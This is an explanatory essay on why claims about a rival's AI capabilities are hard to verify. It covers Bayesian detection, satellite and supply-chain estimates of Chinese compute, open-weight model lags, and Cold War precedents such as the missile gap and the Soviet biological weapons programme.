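# When claims about AI capability cannot be checked: hidden chips, unreleased models and verification

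## Why a rival's capabilities are usually easier to check than its intentions

Governments and companies that compete in artificial intelligence act on what they believe about one another. Some of these beliefs are capability claims, which concern what an actor can do or what it has, such as computer chips, a data centre or an AI model of a given ability. One example is the claim that a rival state has a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips. Others are intention claims, which concern what an actor wants, plans or is willing to risk, such as the claim that the same state would stop building if others stopped too. Many scholars of international politics hold that outsiders can check capability claims far better than intention claims.

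Defence analysts have long used the rule of thumb that threat equals capability times intent, which Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer. Singer's own version was more careful, equating perceived threat with estimated capability times estimated intent. Because the two estimates are multiplied, perceived threat falls to zero if either does, so a state that could be certain its rival had no weapons would not need to know the rival's intentions. Singer was writing about disarmament and wanted states to hand their weapons to the United Nations. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat instead disappeared through a change in intent, when the Soviet Union fell.

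### The reasons for the asymmetry

In *Can China Rise Peacefully?* (2014), the realist scholar John Mearsheimer makes this difference an assumption of his theory of great-power politics. He argues that capabilities are fairly easy to measure because they consist largely of material objects that others can see and count, while intentions are in leaders' heads and can't be seen.

Large armed forces are hard to hide. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, quotes the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal's observation that deployed forces live in identifiable garrisons, have to exercise from time to time, and are too numerous to hide easily. Tanks and shipyards also take years of spending, which leaves traces in budgets and factories. Because they take so long to build, a count from this spring will still be roughly right next spring.

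Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, explains why intentions lack all of these properties in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). Plans to use force are private information. Even in an open democracy, only a handful of people know them, and those people want to keep them secret, face little pressure to reveal them and can lie if pressed. States also have reasons to misrepresent their intentions. Observers cannot take a state's apparent intentions at face value, because a state that plans an attack may pose as peaceful to lull its victim, and a peaceful state may pose as aggressive to deter potential attackers.

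Intentions can also change. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that leaders who sincerely accept the present order cannot bind themselves or their successors to keep accepting it. Leaders change their minds or are replaced, and new opportunities and dangers arise. Rosato regards this as the worst part of the problem. Even if a state knew exactly what a rival plans today, it would not know what the rival will plan in five years, after an election or a shift in the balance of power.

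Jervis concluded from this difference in speed that inspection cannot guarantee that a state will stay friendly, but can relieve immediate worries and warn of future danger. A government that turns hostile still has to build the means to act, and if building takes three years and inspectors can watch, its neighbours have time to respond. Checking capability can therefore partly substitute for checking intention, which nobody knows how to do, but only while the capability is slow to build.

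Honest states do less than they could to make their own intentions easier to check. In a later article, *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis noted that statesmen know how hard it is to determine the intentions of others, yet generally believe that their own are plain, especially when they have no wish to expand. So they rarely ask how their actions look to an adversary or supply evidence that would persuade one.

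### How much of an intention outsiders can read

Some people dispute that intentions are so opaque, and their main argument relies on costly signals, which are actions that a hostile state would be less likely to take than a friendly one. Examples include withdrawing from a foreign war and scrapping weapons that an aggressor would want to keep. A promise of peace doesn't qualify, because a hostile state can make it as easily as a friendly one. As Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe this position, friendly states should always be able to find a gesture that sacrifices enough to be credible but not so much that it is too risky to make. They also note that there was little empirical work on the question.

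Rosato doubts that such gestures are available. Great powers seldom disarm by much, because that would leave them exposed. They cannot easily signal their intentions by buying only defensive weapons either, because states have been unable to agree on which weapons are defensive, as the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 showed. Even with open archives and knowledge of the outcome, historians still argue over whether Imperial Germany wanted security or domination. Four scholars disputed Rosato's claim in an exchange with him in the same journal (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015, *Correspondence*). Rosato then examined historical cases that others regard as examples of trust, including the end of the Cold War, and found mistrust and a struggle for advantage in those as well.

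Yarhi-Milo studied what evidence leaders and intelligence services actually use when they judge an adversary's intentions. The study drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and covered British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Costly actions changed some minds. Carter's opinion of Soviet aims changed drastically after the invasion of Afghanistan, and Reagan's softened through a combination of Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions and their private meetings. But officials disagreed about what the same events showed. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, did not see the invasion as a sign of expansionist aims, and Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, continued to believe the Soviet Union had such aims whatever Gorbachev did.

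Yarhi-Milo deliberately did not assess whether the readings of intentions were correct, so the evidence supports a modest version of the optimists' case, that intentions leave observable signs and leaders sometimes revise their views in response. It gives no reason to think that two observers who start with different views will end up agreeing.

States do not always display their capabilities. Deng Xiaoping's strategic guidance to China in the early 1990s is best known for a phrase that The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* translates as "hide our capabilities and bide our time". Deng added that China should still do something, and according to the article, the two parts together give little basis for inferring China's future plans. The advice to hide capabilities is less ambiguous.

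### What makes a claim checkable

It is more useful to ask how much a possible observation would tell outsiders about a claim than to sort claims into checkable and uncheckable. A claim is checkable when an outsider could make an observation that would be much more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, or the reverse. JISS, an Israeli security think tank, similarly says that a professional intelligence assessment should state what would disconfirm it.

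Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts numbers on this. Suppose that a government suspects a rival of running a secret data centre. Let *p* be the probability that it gives to this before it looks. Let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that its search would find the site if the site were there. Assume for now that the search never raises a false alarm. The search can then come back empty in two ways. Either the site exists and the search missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or there is no site, which has probability 1 − *p*. The probability that the site exists, given that the search found nothing, is the share of the missed site in the total:

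*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose the government's suspicion is 0.30 before a search that finds nothing. If *d* is 0.9, its suspicion falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.70), or about 0.04, and it can reasonably turn to other worries. If *d* is 0.2, its suspicion falls only to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.70), or about 0.26, which is almost as high as before the search.

The same formula shows how a search affects a disagreement between two officials, one who starts at 0.30 and a more hawkish colleague who starts at 0.70.

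| Belief before the search | After an empty search with *d* = 0.9 | After an empty search with *d* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

The good search shrinks the gap between the officials from 40 percentage points to about 15, while the poor search barely changes it, and each official can reasonably cite the empty result.

This matters because views about intentions affect the starting number. An official who thinks a rival is hostile and deceitful will think it more likely that the rival has built something in secret. Yarhi-Milo found circular reasoning of this kind in American intelligence estimates of the Soviet Union. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities, then used those estimates to infer intentions. When *d* is high, the evidence soon outweighs such assumptions, but when *d* is low, a capability estimate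 may reflect little more than the analyst's opinion about intentions.

Repeating a poor search helps only if the searches are independent. Ten independent searches, each with a *d* of 0.2, would together miss an existing site about 11 per cent of the time, which makes them nearly as good as a single search with a *d* of 0.9. But if the site is in a tunnel and all ten searches use photographs from above, the later searches add nothing to the first.

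If there are no false alarms, as assumed so far, one sighting proves that a site exists. But if the search reports a site 10 per cent of the time when there is none, a positive report with a *d* of 0.9 raises the suspicion of 0.30 only to about 0.79. Mistaken positive evidence about Iraq's alleged weapons before the 2003 war did a good deal of harm. *d* is also an estimate that depends on a guess about how well the rival hides things, so a searcher that overrates its own methods will be too reassured when it finds nothing.

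The same reasoning applies to claims about intentions. A friendly speech is about as likely from a hostile government as from a peaceful one, so it should not change the listener's estimate of whether the government is hostile. Costly signals are attempts to do something that a hostile state would be less likely to do. Capabilities and intentions therefore differ in degree. Tank divisions and shipyards usually have a high *d* and a secret plan has a low one, but a given capability may still be hard to find.

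### The four layers of an AI capability claim

"The rival is ahead in AI" combines several statements, and *d* differs for each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) separately considers where a country's AI chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether a test of a finished model is authentic. If we also distinguish owning chips from running them in a data centre, an AI capability claim has four layers.

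The bottom layer is the chips that an actor owns. AI developers use specialised chips for compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Because these chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the compute of an H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. A chip that does twice the work of an H100 counts as two. The conversion is approximate because a chip's speed relative to an H100 varies by task. Chips are material objects of the kind Mearsheimer had in mind, and Scher and Thiergart note that they come from a narrow supply chain, which makes them easier to track from the factory. But chips are small, and outsiders count them mainly through records of production, sale and shipment, and seldom by looking at them.

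Chips become useful at scale once they are installed in a data centre with power, cooling and fast connections between machines. A large data centre is the nearest thing in AI to Lowenthal's garrison because it is bulky, stays in one place and draws electricity whenever it runs. Even so, Scher and Thiergart expect that secret data centres may be hard to detect, and would rather track the chips. One of their reasons is distributed training, in which several sites work on the same model. A developer could hide a large project by spreading it over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, none of which would stand out.

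The activity inside a data centre is harder to check than the building itself. In a training run, chips adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over a long series of calculations. The same chips can also run finished models for customers. An outside observer may know the building's size and electricity supply without knowing which of the two the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think that telling them apart by measures such as power consumption would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state were trying to deceive the observer. A training run is also a temporary event, so a visitor who arrives after it has ended finds the same racks of chips as before.

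The top layer is what the resulting model can do, which is usually what a rival cares about. A trained model is a file of numbers, and its size reveals little about its abilities, so outsiders have to test it by giving it tasks. How well they can do this depends on the developer. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, outsiders can run any tests they like. If the public can use the model only through the developer's own service, outsiders can still give it tasks and record the answers. They cannot test an unreleased model, which only its developer or a few chosen users can use. The unreleased model may be the one that matters most if it is a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general ability reached so far.

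Scher and Thiergart list some difficulties that would remain between states even with access: making sure that the model under test is the real one, protecting both sides' secrets during the test, and having tests that measure the right thing. A test can show that a model is able to do something, but a failed test is weaker evidence that it can't, because a better tester might have got the same model to do it. In the formula's terms, each test has its own *d*.

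Military analysts have faced a similar problem in judging armies, where counting is the easier part. Yarhi-Milo recounts that in April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November, the British military attaché in Berlin correctly predicted war in the autumn of 1939, when he expected the German army to be at peak efficiency. Britain had been tracking the army's growth for years, yet the two estimates of when Germany could fight differed by more than two years.

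An actor with very little compute cannot train a frontier model, so a reliable count of its chips limits how capable a model it could have built itself. That limit rises as better algorithms get more ability out of the same chips. It also does not apply to theft, because an actor that steals a model's parameters gains an ability its own chips could never have produced, and needs far less compute to run the model than the developer needed to train it. A large chip count is even weaker evidence that an actor has built a capable model, since an owner of 100,000 chips may have trained an excellent model, a mediocre one or none.

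Hardware also changes more slowly than models, whose capabilities can change about as fast as intentions. A data centre takes a long time to build, which gives the sort of warning that Jervis hoped inspection would provide. Copying a model file takes hours, and a developer that finishes a training run can have a considerably stronger model than it had that morning, with no change that a satellite could photograph.

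### What lowers the chance of detection

How far the old asymmetry holds for AI therefore depends on *d* at the layer in question. Three circumstances push it down.

Capabilities are harder to check when chips go missing from the records. If smugglers or resellers move chips to an unknown owner, the count of that owner's compute will be too low, and estimates based on that count will be wrong too. Investigators would also use shipping records to learn where to look for a data centre. Without those records, they would have to search a whole country instead of a few addresses.

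State secrecy can hinder more methods of detection. The historian Calder Walton observes that accurate Cold War warnings about an adversary's intentions and capabilities seldom, if ever, came from one kind of intelligence, and relied on combinations of human and technical sources. A government that controls its territory can work against several of these at once by putting a site underground, forbidding its staff to talk and keeping its purchases out of public accounts. This lowers the *d* of each method and also makes the methods fail together, so several empty searches provide little more evidence than one.

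The remaining case is a model that a company keeps in-house, which can be hidden without tunnels or smugglers. The company may publish or hint at its test results, but outsiders have no model to check them against. The few people who know what the system can do may want to keep it secret, are under limited pressure to reveal it, and have commercial reasons to make it sound stronger or weaker than it is. Rosato's account of why nobody can read a great power's intentions applies almost exactly to this capability.

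## The case that large AI programmes cannot stay hidden

A finished model is easy to hide, but building one at the frontier takes many chips, a lot of electricity and billions of dollars. Researchers in compute governance, who study how governments could use chips and data centres to oversee AI, argue that nobody can gather all of this in secret. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who has how much compute, applies the argument using satellite images, customs records and other public sources. The claim is about programmes big enough to compete at the frontier, and Epoch AI accepts that smaller data centres may escape notice.

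### The traces of a large programme

Production of advanced AI chips depends on a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI processors, including Nvidia's. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a processor fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC also does much of the work of joining memory and processor in a single package. A buyer who wanted a million extra chips would need capacity from all of these firms, and other customers would notice the shortage.

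American export controls have pushed China to make more of its own chips, but outsiders can estimate that output too. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the number of chips Huawei makes by their performance and found that its total compute output is roughly 25 times smaller than Nvidia's. Customs records help outsiders track chips that cross borders. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Smuggling makes the Chinese share less certain.

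AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, which the data centre has to release outdoors. Analysts can therefore estimate how much power a building can use from its cooling equipment, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes. Commercial satellite images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better let them count the cooling units and the fans on each one. Free, low-resolution images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are good enough to date the clearing of land and the completion of roofs. A cooling estimate can contradict an owner's claim. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, when Musk announced that the Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee had reached one gigawatt, Epoch AI published an image that suggested cooling for only about 350 megawatts.

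Such sites also leave paperwork. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the capital cost of that one site at $35.8 billion, a sum that is hard to keep out of company accounts and lenders' files. Builders also need permits, at least in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presents a database that combines permits with satellite images. At launch it covered 13 large American sites with a total of about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, only about 15 per cent of the compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide.

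The people who work on a large AI programme can also reveal that it exists. A frontier programme needs specialists who are known to colleagues elsewhere, and those colleagues may notice if the specialists stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. AI researchers also change employers often, and some talk about their work. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, discusses its computing infrastructure and Huawei's systems in detail. The claims in such a leak still need checking, and Tech Buzz China had to compare these with technical papers and supply-chain data.

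Developers also reveal a good deal by choice, because a company that has spent billions on chips needs customers. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google DeepMind gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October. If competition keeps such delays short, a company's best product is a fair guide to its best model. The argument is weaker for government-funded programmes, which can do without customers.

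### Working out the size of a Chinese data centre

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its compute from outside.

Cottier and Bye began by working out which buildings were likely to contain AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded the north zone because its buildings have few cooling towers, and modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power as average servers in the same space. This left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment. They estimated from the type, size and number of the cooling units that the four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. This estimate is rough, because real cooling capacity can be between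 half and twice the model's figure, depending on fan speed.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* next looks for signs that the buildings are in use. Vapour above a cooling tower suggests that a building is operating, and so do the coloured ghosts that turning fan blades leave in satellite images. Three of the buildings showed such signs. The fourth did not, although a local government announcement said that it had passed a completion filing in September 2026. The paper also allows for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent for the surrounding district. That lowers the estimate from 286 megawatts to about 216, and leaving out the fourth building lowers it to 170.

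The images cannot show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred this from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips enter service four months after they are sold. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the 910Cs amount to roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents. Including the older chips, the estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

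Horinger is about 7 per cent of the size of Colossus 2, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The uncertainty is wide, but even the top of the interval is only about 13 per cent. Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Comparing single sites exaggerates the gap between the countries, though. On the customs-based figures, China has about one seventh as much compute as the United States.

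Outsiders can also foresee some growth in computing capacity without inspecting a site. Only one new building was under construction at Horinger in August 2026, and earlier ones took about two years from the start of the shell to full operation. Epoch AI therefore expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which gives rivals more than a year's warning.

### Testing the models themselves

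Outsiders can test the capability of open-weight models directly, without examining the hardware. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so these tests also provide evidence about how far China is behind. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, its own results put the model about level with two leading American models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis published its own score the same day. That score placed Kimi slightly above GPT-6 Astra and slightly below Opus 5.5, so Moonshot's claim held up fairly well. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November.

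Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as well as the open-weight model on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag had grown only because time had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own general index, found an average lag of about four months since January 2026.

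The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. It scored 160, between two OpenAI models from March and April, while the leaders had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests. The British government's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, and put it four to seven months behind. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for previous open-weight models, so the lag may be shrinking.

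Governments can run the same sort of test on a rival's model without asking the rival's permission. In July 2026 American and British officials published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The same model was only 95 days behind at its release by Raschka's general measure.

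The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, but only four to six months on tests with public ones. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All of these figures compare released models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones.

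### The missile gap

The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 is the best-known example of outside observation settling an argument about a rival's strength. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it used a rocket of the same type to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December the American intelligence agencies predicted in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviets would have up to ten prototype missiles ready for use by mid-1959 at the latest. By August 1958 the agencies thought the Soviets could have 100 missiles in about 1960 and 500 a year or two later.

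These were estimates of what Soviet industry could build, because nobody had found the missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the claim that America was falling behind. American U-2 spy planes had found few launch sites, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Their *d* was therefore low, and US Air Force intelligence could reasonably say the missiles were somewhere else.

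In August 1960 the first successful satellite of the secret Corona programme returned film that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Analysts also knew where to look, because the early Soviet missile was so large that it had to travel by rail. Even so, the joint estimate in June 1961 was 50 to 100 launchers, though the Air Force thought there were more and the Army and Navy only a few. After further Corona missions, the September estimate was 10 to 25, and later evidence suggested that even this was too high. The agencies gave up their belief in a Soviet lead, which had lasted nearly four years, within months of getting good photographs.

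The photographs were persuasive because missile sites were large, stayed in one place and needed railways. Big data centres are about as conspicuous, but trained models are not, so the precedent supports much more confidence about detecting hardware than about detecting software.

### Whether outsiders see only a minimum

Critics object that such sightings only set a lower bound. Epoch AI can show that Huawei has a site of roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, but photographs of known sites cannot rule out others.

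The usual reply is that chip production limits how large a hidden programme could be. Huawei would need about 1.46 million Ascend 910C chips to match Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye estimate that it had sold 907,000 by the end of March 2026, so a secret site would have fallen well short even with all of them. Memory also limits future output. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. Counts of Chinese chips may also overstate their usefulness, because the chips' software is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

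Supporters can also argue that a large site leaves many separate traces, and that a secret one would have to avoid them all. A government can suppress several of these traces at once inside its own borders, but it has little power over the records of a Dutch toolmaker or a Korean memory firm. This argument weakens as China replaces foreign suppliers with its own.

The upper bound is most certain for chips made in China. Foreign chips that the country has bought or smuggled add to the total, and estimates of those are much less certain. A count of chips also doesn't show how their owner uses them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its compute without better information, and proposes rules requiring sellers to identify their customers.

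## The case for planning against capabilities that cannot be seen

For nearly two decades the Soviet Union hid the largest biological weapons programme in history behind a civilian drug and biotechnology industry. Western governments had suspicions but badly underestimated its size. If a state can hide a programme with factories and tens of thousands of workers, its rivals have reason to prepare for some capabilities they have not found.

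### A weapons programme with a civilian front

The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which both superpowers signed in April 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. A British draft had included on-site inspection, but American and Soviet negotiators removed it. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing.

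Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. According to Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, it had 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 staff, and the Ministry of Defence's own facilities had about 15,000 more. Civilian biotechnology never made up much more than 15 per cent of the work at any Biopreparat site. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the whole programme. At least seven or eight were reserve plants, which together could have started producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

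The civilian cover worked because the same equipment serves civilian and weapons work. A vaccine plant and an anthrax plant both need fermenters, sealed rooms and people who can grow dangerous microbes. The American Defense Intelligence Agency noted that studies of virulence, infective dose and the behaviour of aerosols are useful for both public health and weapons. Analysts could therefore learn very little from a satellite photograph of such a plant. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Soviet authorities also classified the programme more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. Few people in the West were looking. Davis recalls that governments closed intelligence desks after the convention, and that in 1979 a senior British official still called the biological threat "nebulous".

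### What outsiders believed, from Sverdlovsk to 1992

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk because maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), the first report appeared that October in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt, and the CIA thought the evidence too thin to blame a weapons programme. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant.

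By about March 1980 an American interagency committee saw a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme, according to the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*. The State Department dissented. It agreed that the accident had involved weapons stocks, but did not think the evidence showed that production was continuing.

Moscow said that the victims had eaten tainted meat. This could have been true, since anthrax occurred naturally in the region. The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to examine its evidence, and Meselson was not persuaded. Most of the reports came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. As late as 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

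Access to the city settled the matter. Meselson led teams there in 1992 and 1993, and they saw autopsy slides showing the characteristic damage of inhaled anthrax. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) then showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running downwind from the plant. The slides and the victims' addresses had existed since 1979, so outsiders could have checked the claim all along if the Soviet government had let them in.

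Outsiders learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Britain and the United States protested in private the following spring. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reproduces the talking points that Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze used in reply that August, which included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious than before. A senior Biopreparat official, Kanatjan Alibekov, defected in 1992. Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation to President Bush in February of that year and publicly in May.

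Wampler and Blanton conclude that the Reagan administration's accusations about the programme had, if anything, understated it. But the administration's readiness to believe the worst also led it to accuse Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, a charge that proved unsubstantiated.

Much remained uncertain even after the confession. Davis writes that the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles with plague warheads before 1985, but Leitenberg found no evidence of them. In 2014, when Leitenberg wrote, the Ministry of Defence's three main laboratories were still closed to foreigners.

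The Soviet case weakens the argument that a large programme cannot be kept secret, but only partly, because Biopreparat did not need a million chips from Taiwan or a gigawatt of electricity, as a large AI programme might. It is a better precedent for secret work in a known data centre than for a secret data centre. It also doesn't show that preparing would have been worthwhile, because there was no war in which the Soviet Union might have used these weapons.

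### Why states hide some strengths and show others

Some military capabilities, unlike a new tank, stop working once a rival learns of them, because they exploit a weakness that the rival would then fix. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these clandestine capabilities and describe the dilemma they create. A secret capability cannot deter anybody. If the owner merely asserts that it exists, the rival may not believe it, and if the owner demonstrates it, the rival can start on a countermeasure.

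Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability when it could replace what it might lose and doubts that its rival can respond effectively. Long recounts in International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021) how the United States first hid and later revealed its tracking of Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s it kept the tracking secret because it had no other source of such good warning and thought the Soviets could easily fix the weakness. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the Soviets built longer-range missiles that let their submarines stay near home. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered some of the capability and believed that the Soviets would have great trouble building quieter submarines. Admirals then discussed the tracking openly in Congress to persuade Moscow that it could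 not catch up.

States would mostly conceal an AI system that finds unknown flaws in a rival's software, because a flaw is useless to an attacker once the rival has patched it, which may take a few lines of code. The system would lose less of its value than the flaw does, since it can look for others. Its owner could reveal two or three flaws as a warning and keep the rest secret, which fits the advice of Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, to show what a weapon can do while hiding how it does it.

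A government that can break a rival's codes has even stronger reasons to keep quiet about it. If the rival finds out, it can quickly move its most sensitive messages to another cipher, even if replacing the old one everywhere takes years. For almost three decades after the Second World War, Britain said nothing publicly about having read Germany's Enigma messages. Outsiders should expect a rival to be silent about such capabilities whether or not it has them, so its silence should not reassure them.

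States may also want to keep rivals uncertain about their strength for reasons unrelated to fragile weapons. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) model two states that decide how much to arm and then bargain, going to war if the bargaining fails. They show that even though neither state has private information at the start, each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, despite the risk of war this creates. If a rival were certain that a state had armed heavily, it would make concessions, and the state could then save money by secretly arming less. A rival that understands this cannot be certain that the state has armed heavily.

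*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) models how hidden military investments can lead to war. In the model, peace prevails if everyone can see military investments, because the threat of preventive war deters a state from making a large one. But if investments can go undetected, a state may be tempted to build up its military and present its rivals with a fait accompli. The rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a buildup.

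### When to prepare without proof

A government that cannot settle whether a capability exists still has to decide what to do about it. Let *p* be the probability that the rival has the capability, *L* the loss the government would suffer if it were caught unprepared, and *C* the cost of preparing. If preparation would prevent the whole loss, it is worth its cost when

*pL* > *C*

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. Proof doesn't come into it. If the loss would be ten times the cost of preparing, the threshold is 0.10, and a government should prepare for something that it thinks probably does not exist.

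In the opening example, an empty search left the official's suspicion at 0.04 when the detection probability *d* was 0.9, and at 0.26 when it was 0.2. With a threshold of 0.10, the government should prepare if the search had the lower detection probability but can save its money if it had the higher one, even though both searches found nothing.

Preparation rarely prevents the whole loss, which raises the threshold for preparing. If it would prevent only a quarter of the loss, the threshold in this example rises to 0.40, and even a government with a suspicion of 0.26 should not prepare. But a vaccine or a new encryption system takes years to introduce, so a government that waits for proof may start too late to be ready.

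Some officials and analysts reason about AI in this way. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the American government could pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance said he did not know, and worried that China might carry on during a pause and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese-controlled AI. His answer rested on what a rival might do and how much America would lose if it did. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the RAND Corporation asked the American government to prepare for, among other things, an AI so good at finding flaws in cyber defences that its owner could disable a rival's ability to strike back. They presented this as a possibility, not a forecast. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang went further in *Superintelligence Strategy*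 (2025), expecting states to sabotage a rival's AI project before it could give that rival dominance.

### How the rule goes wrong

The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of *p*, which a weak search barely changes. With a threshold of 0.10, an empty search with a *d* of 0.9 changes the advice for anyone whose initial estimate was between 0.10 and about 0.53. With a *d* of 0.2, it changes the advice only for initial estimates between 0.10 and about 0.12.

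A very large *L* makes this worse. If the feared loss is a thousand times the cost of preparing, the threshold falls to 0.001, and officials who start at 0.30 would need an empty search with a *d* above 0.997 before they stopped preparing. No intelligence service can search a hostile country that thoroughly. People who think a rival's AI could cause a loss close to national extinction have in effect decided to prepare regardless of the evidence.

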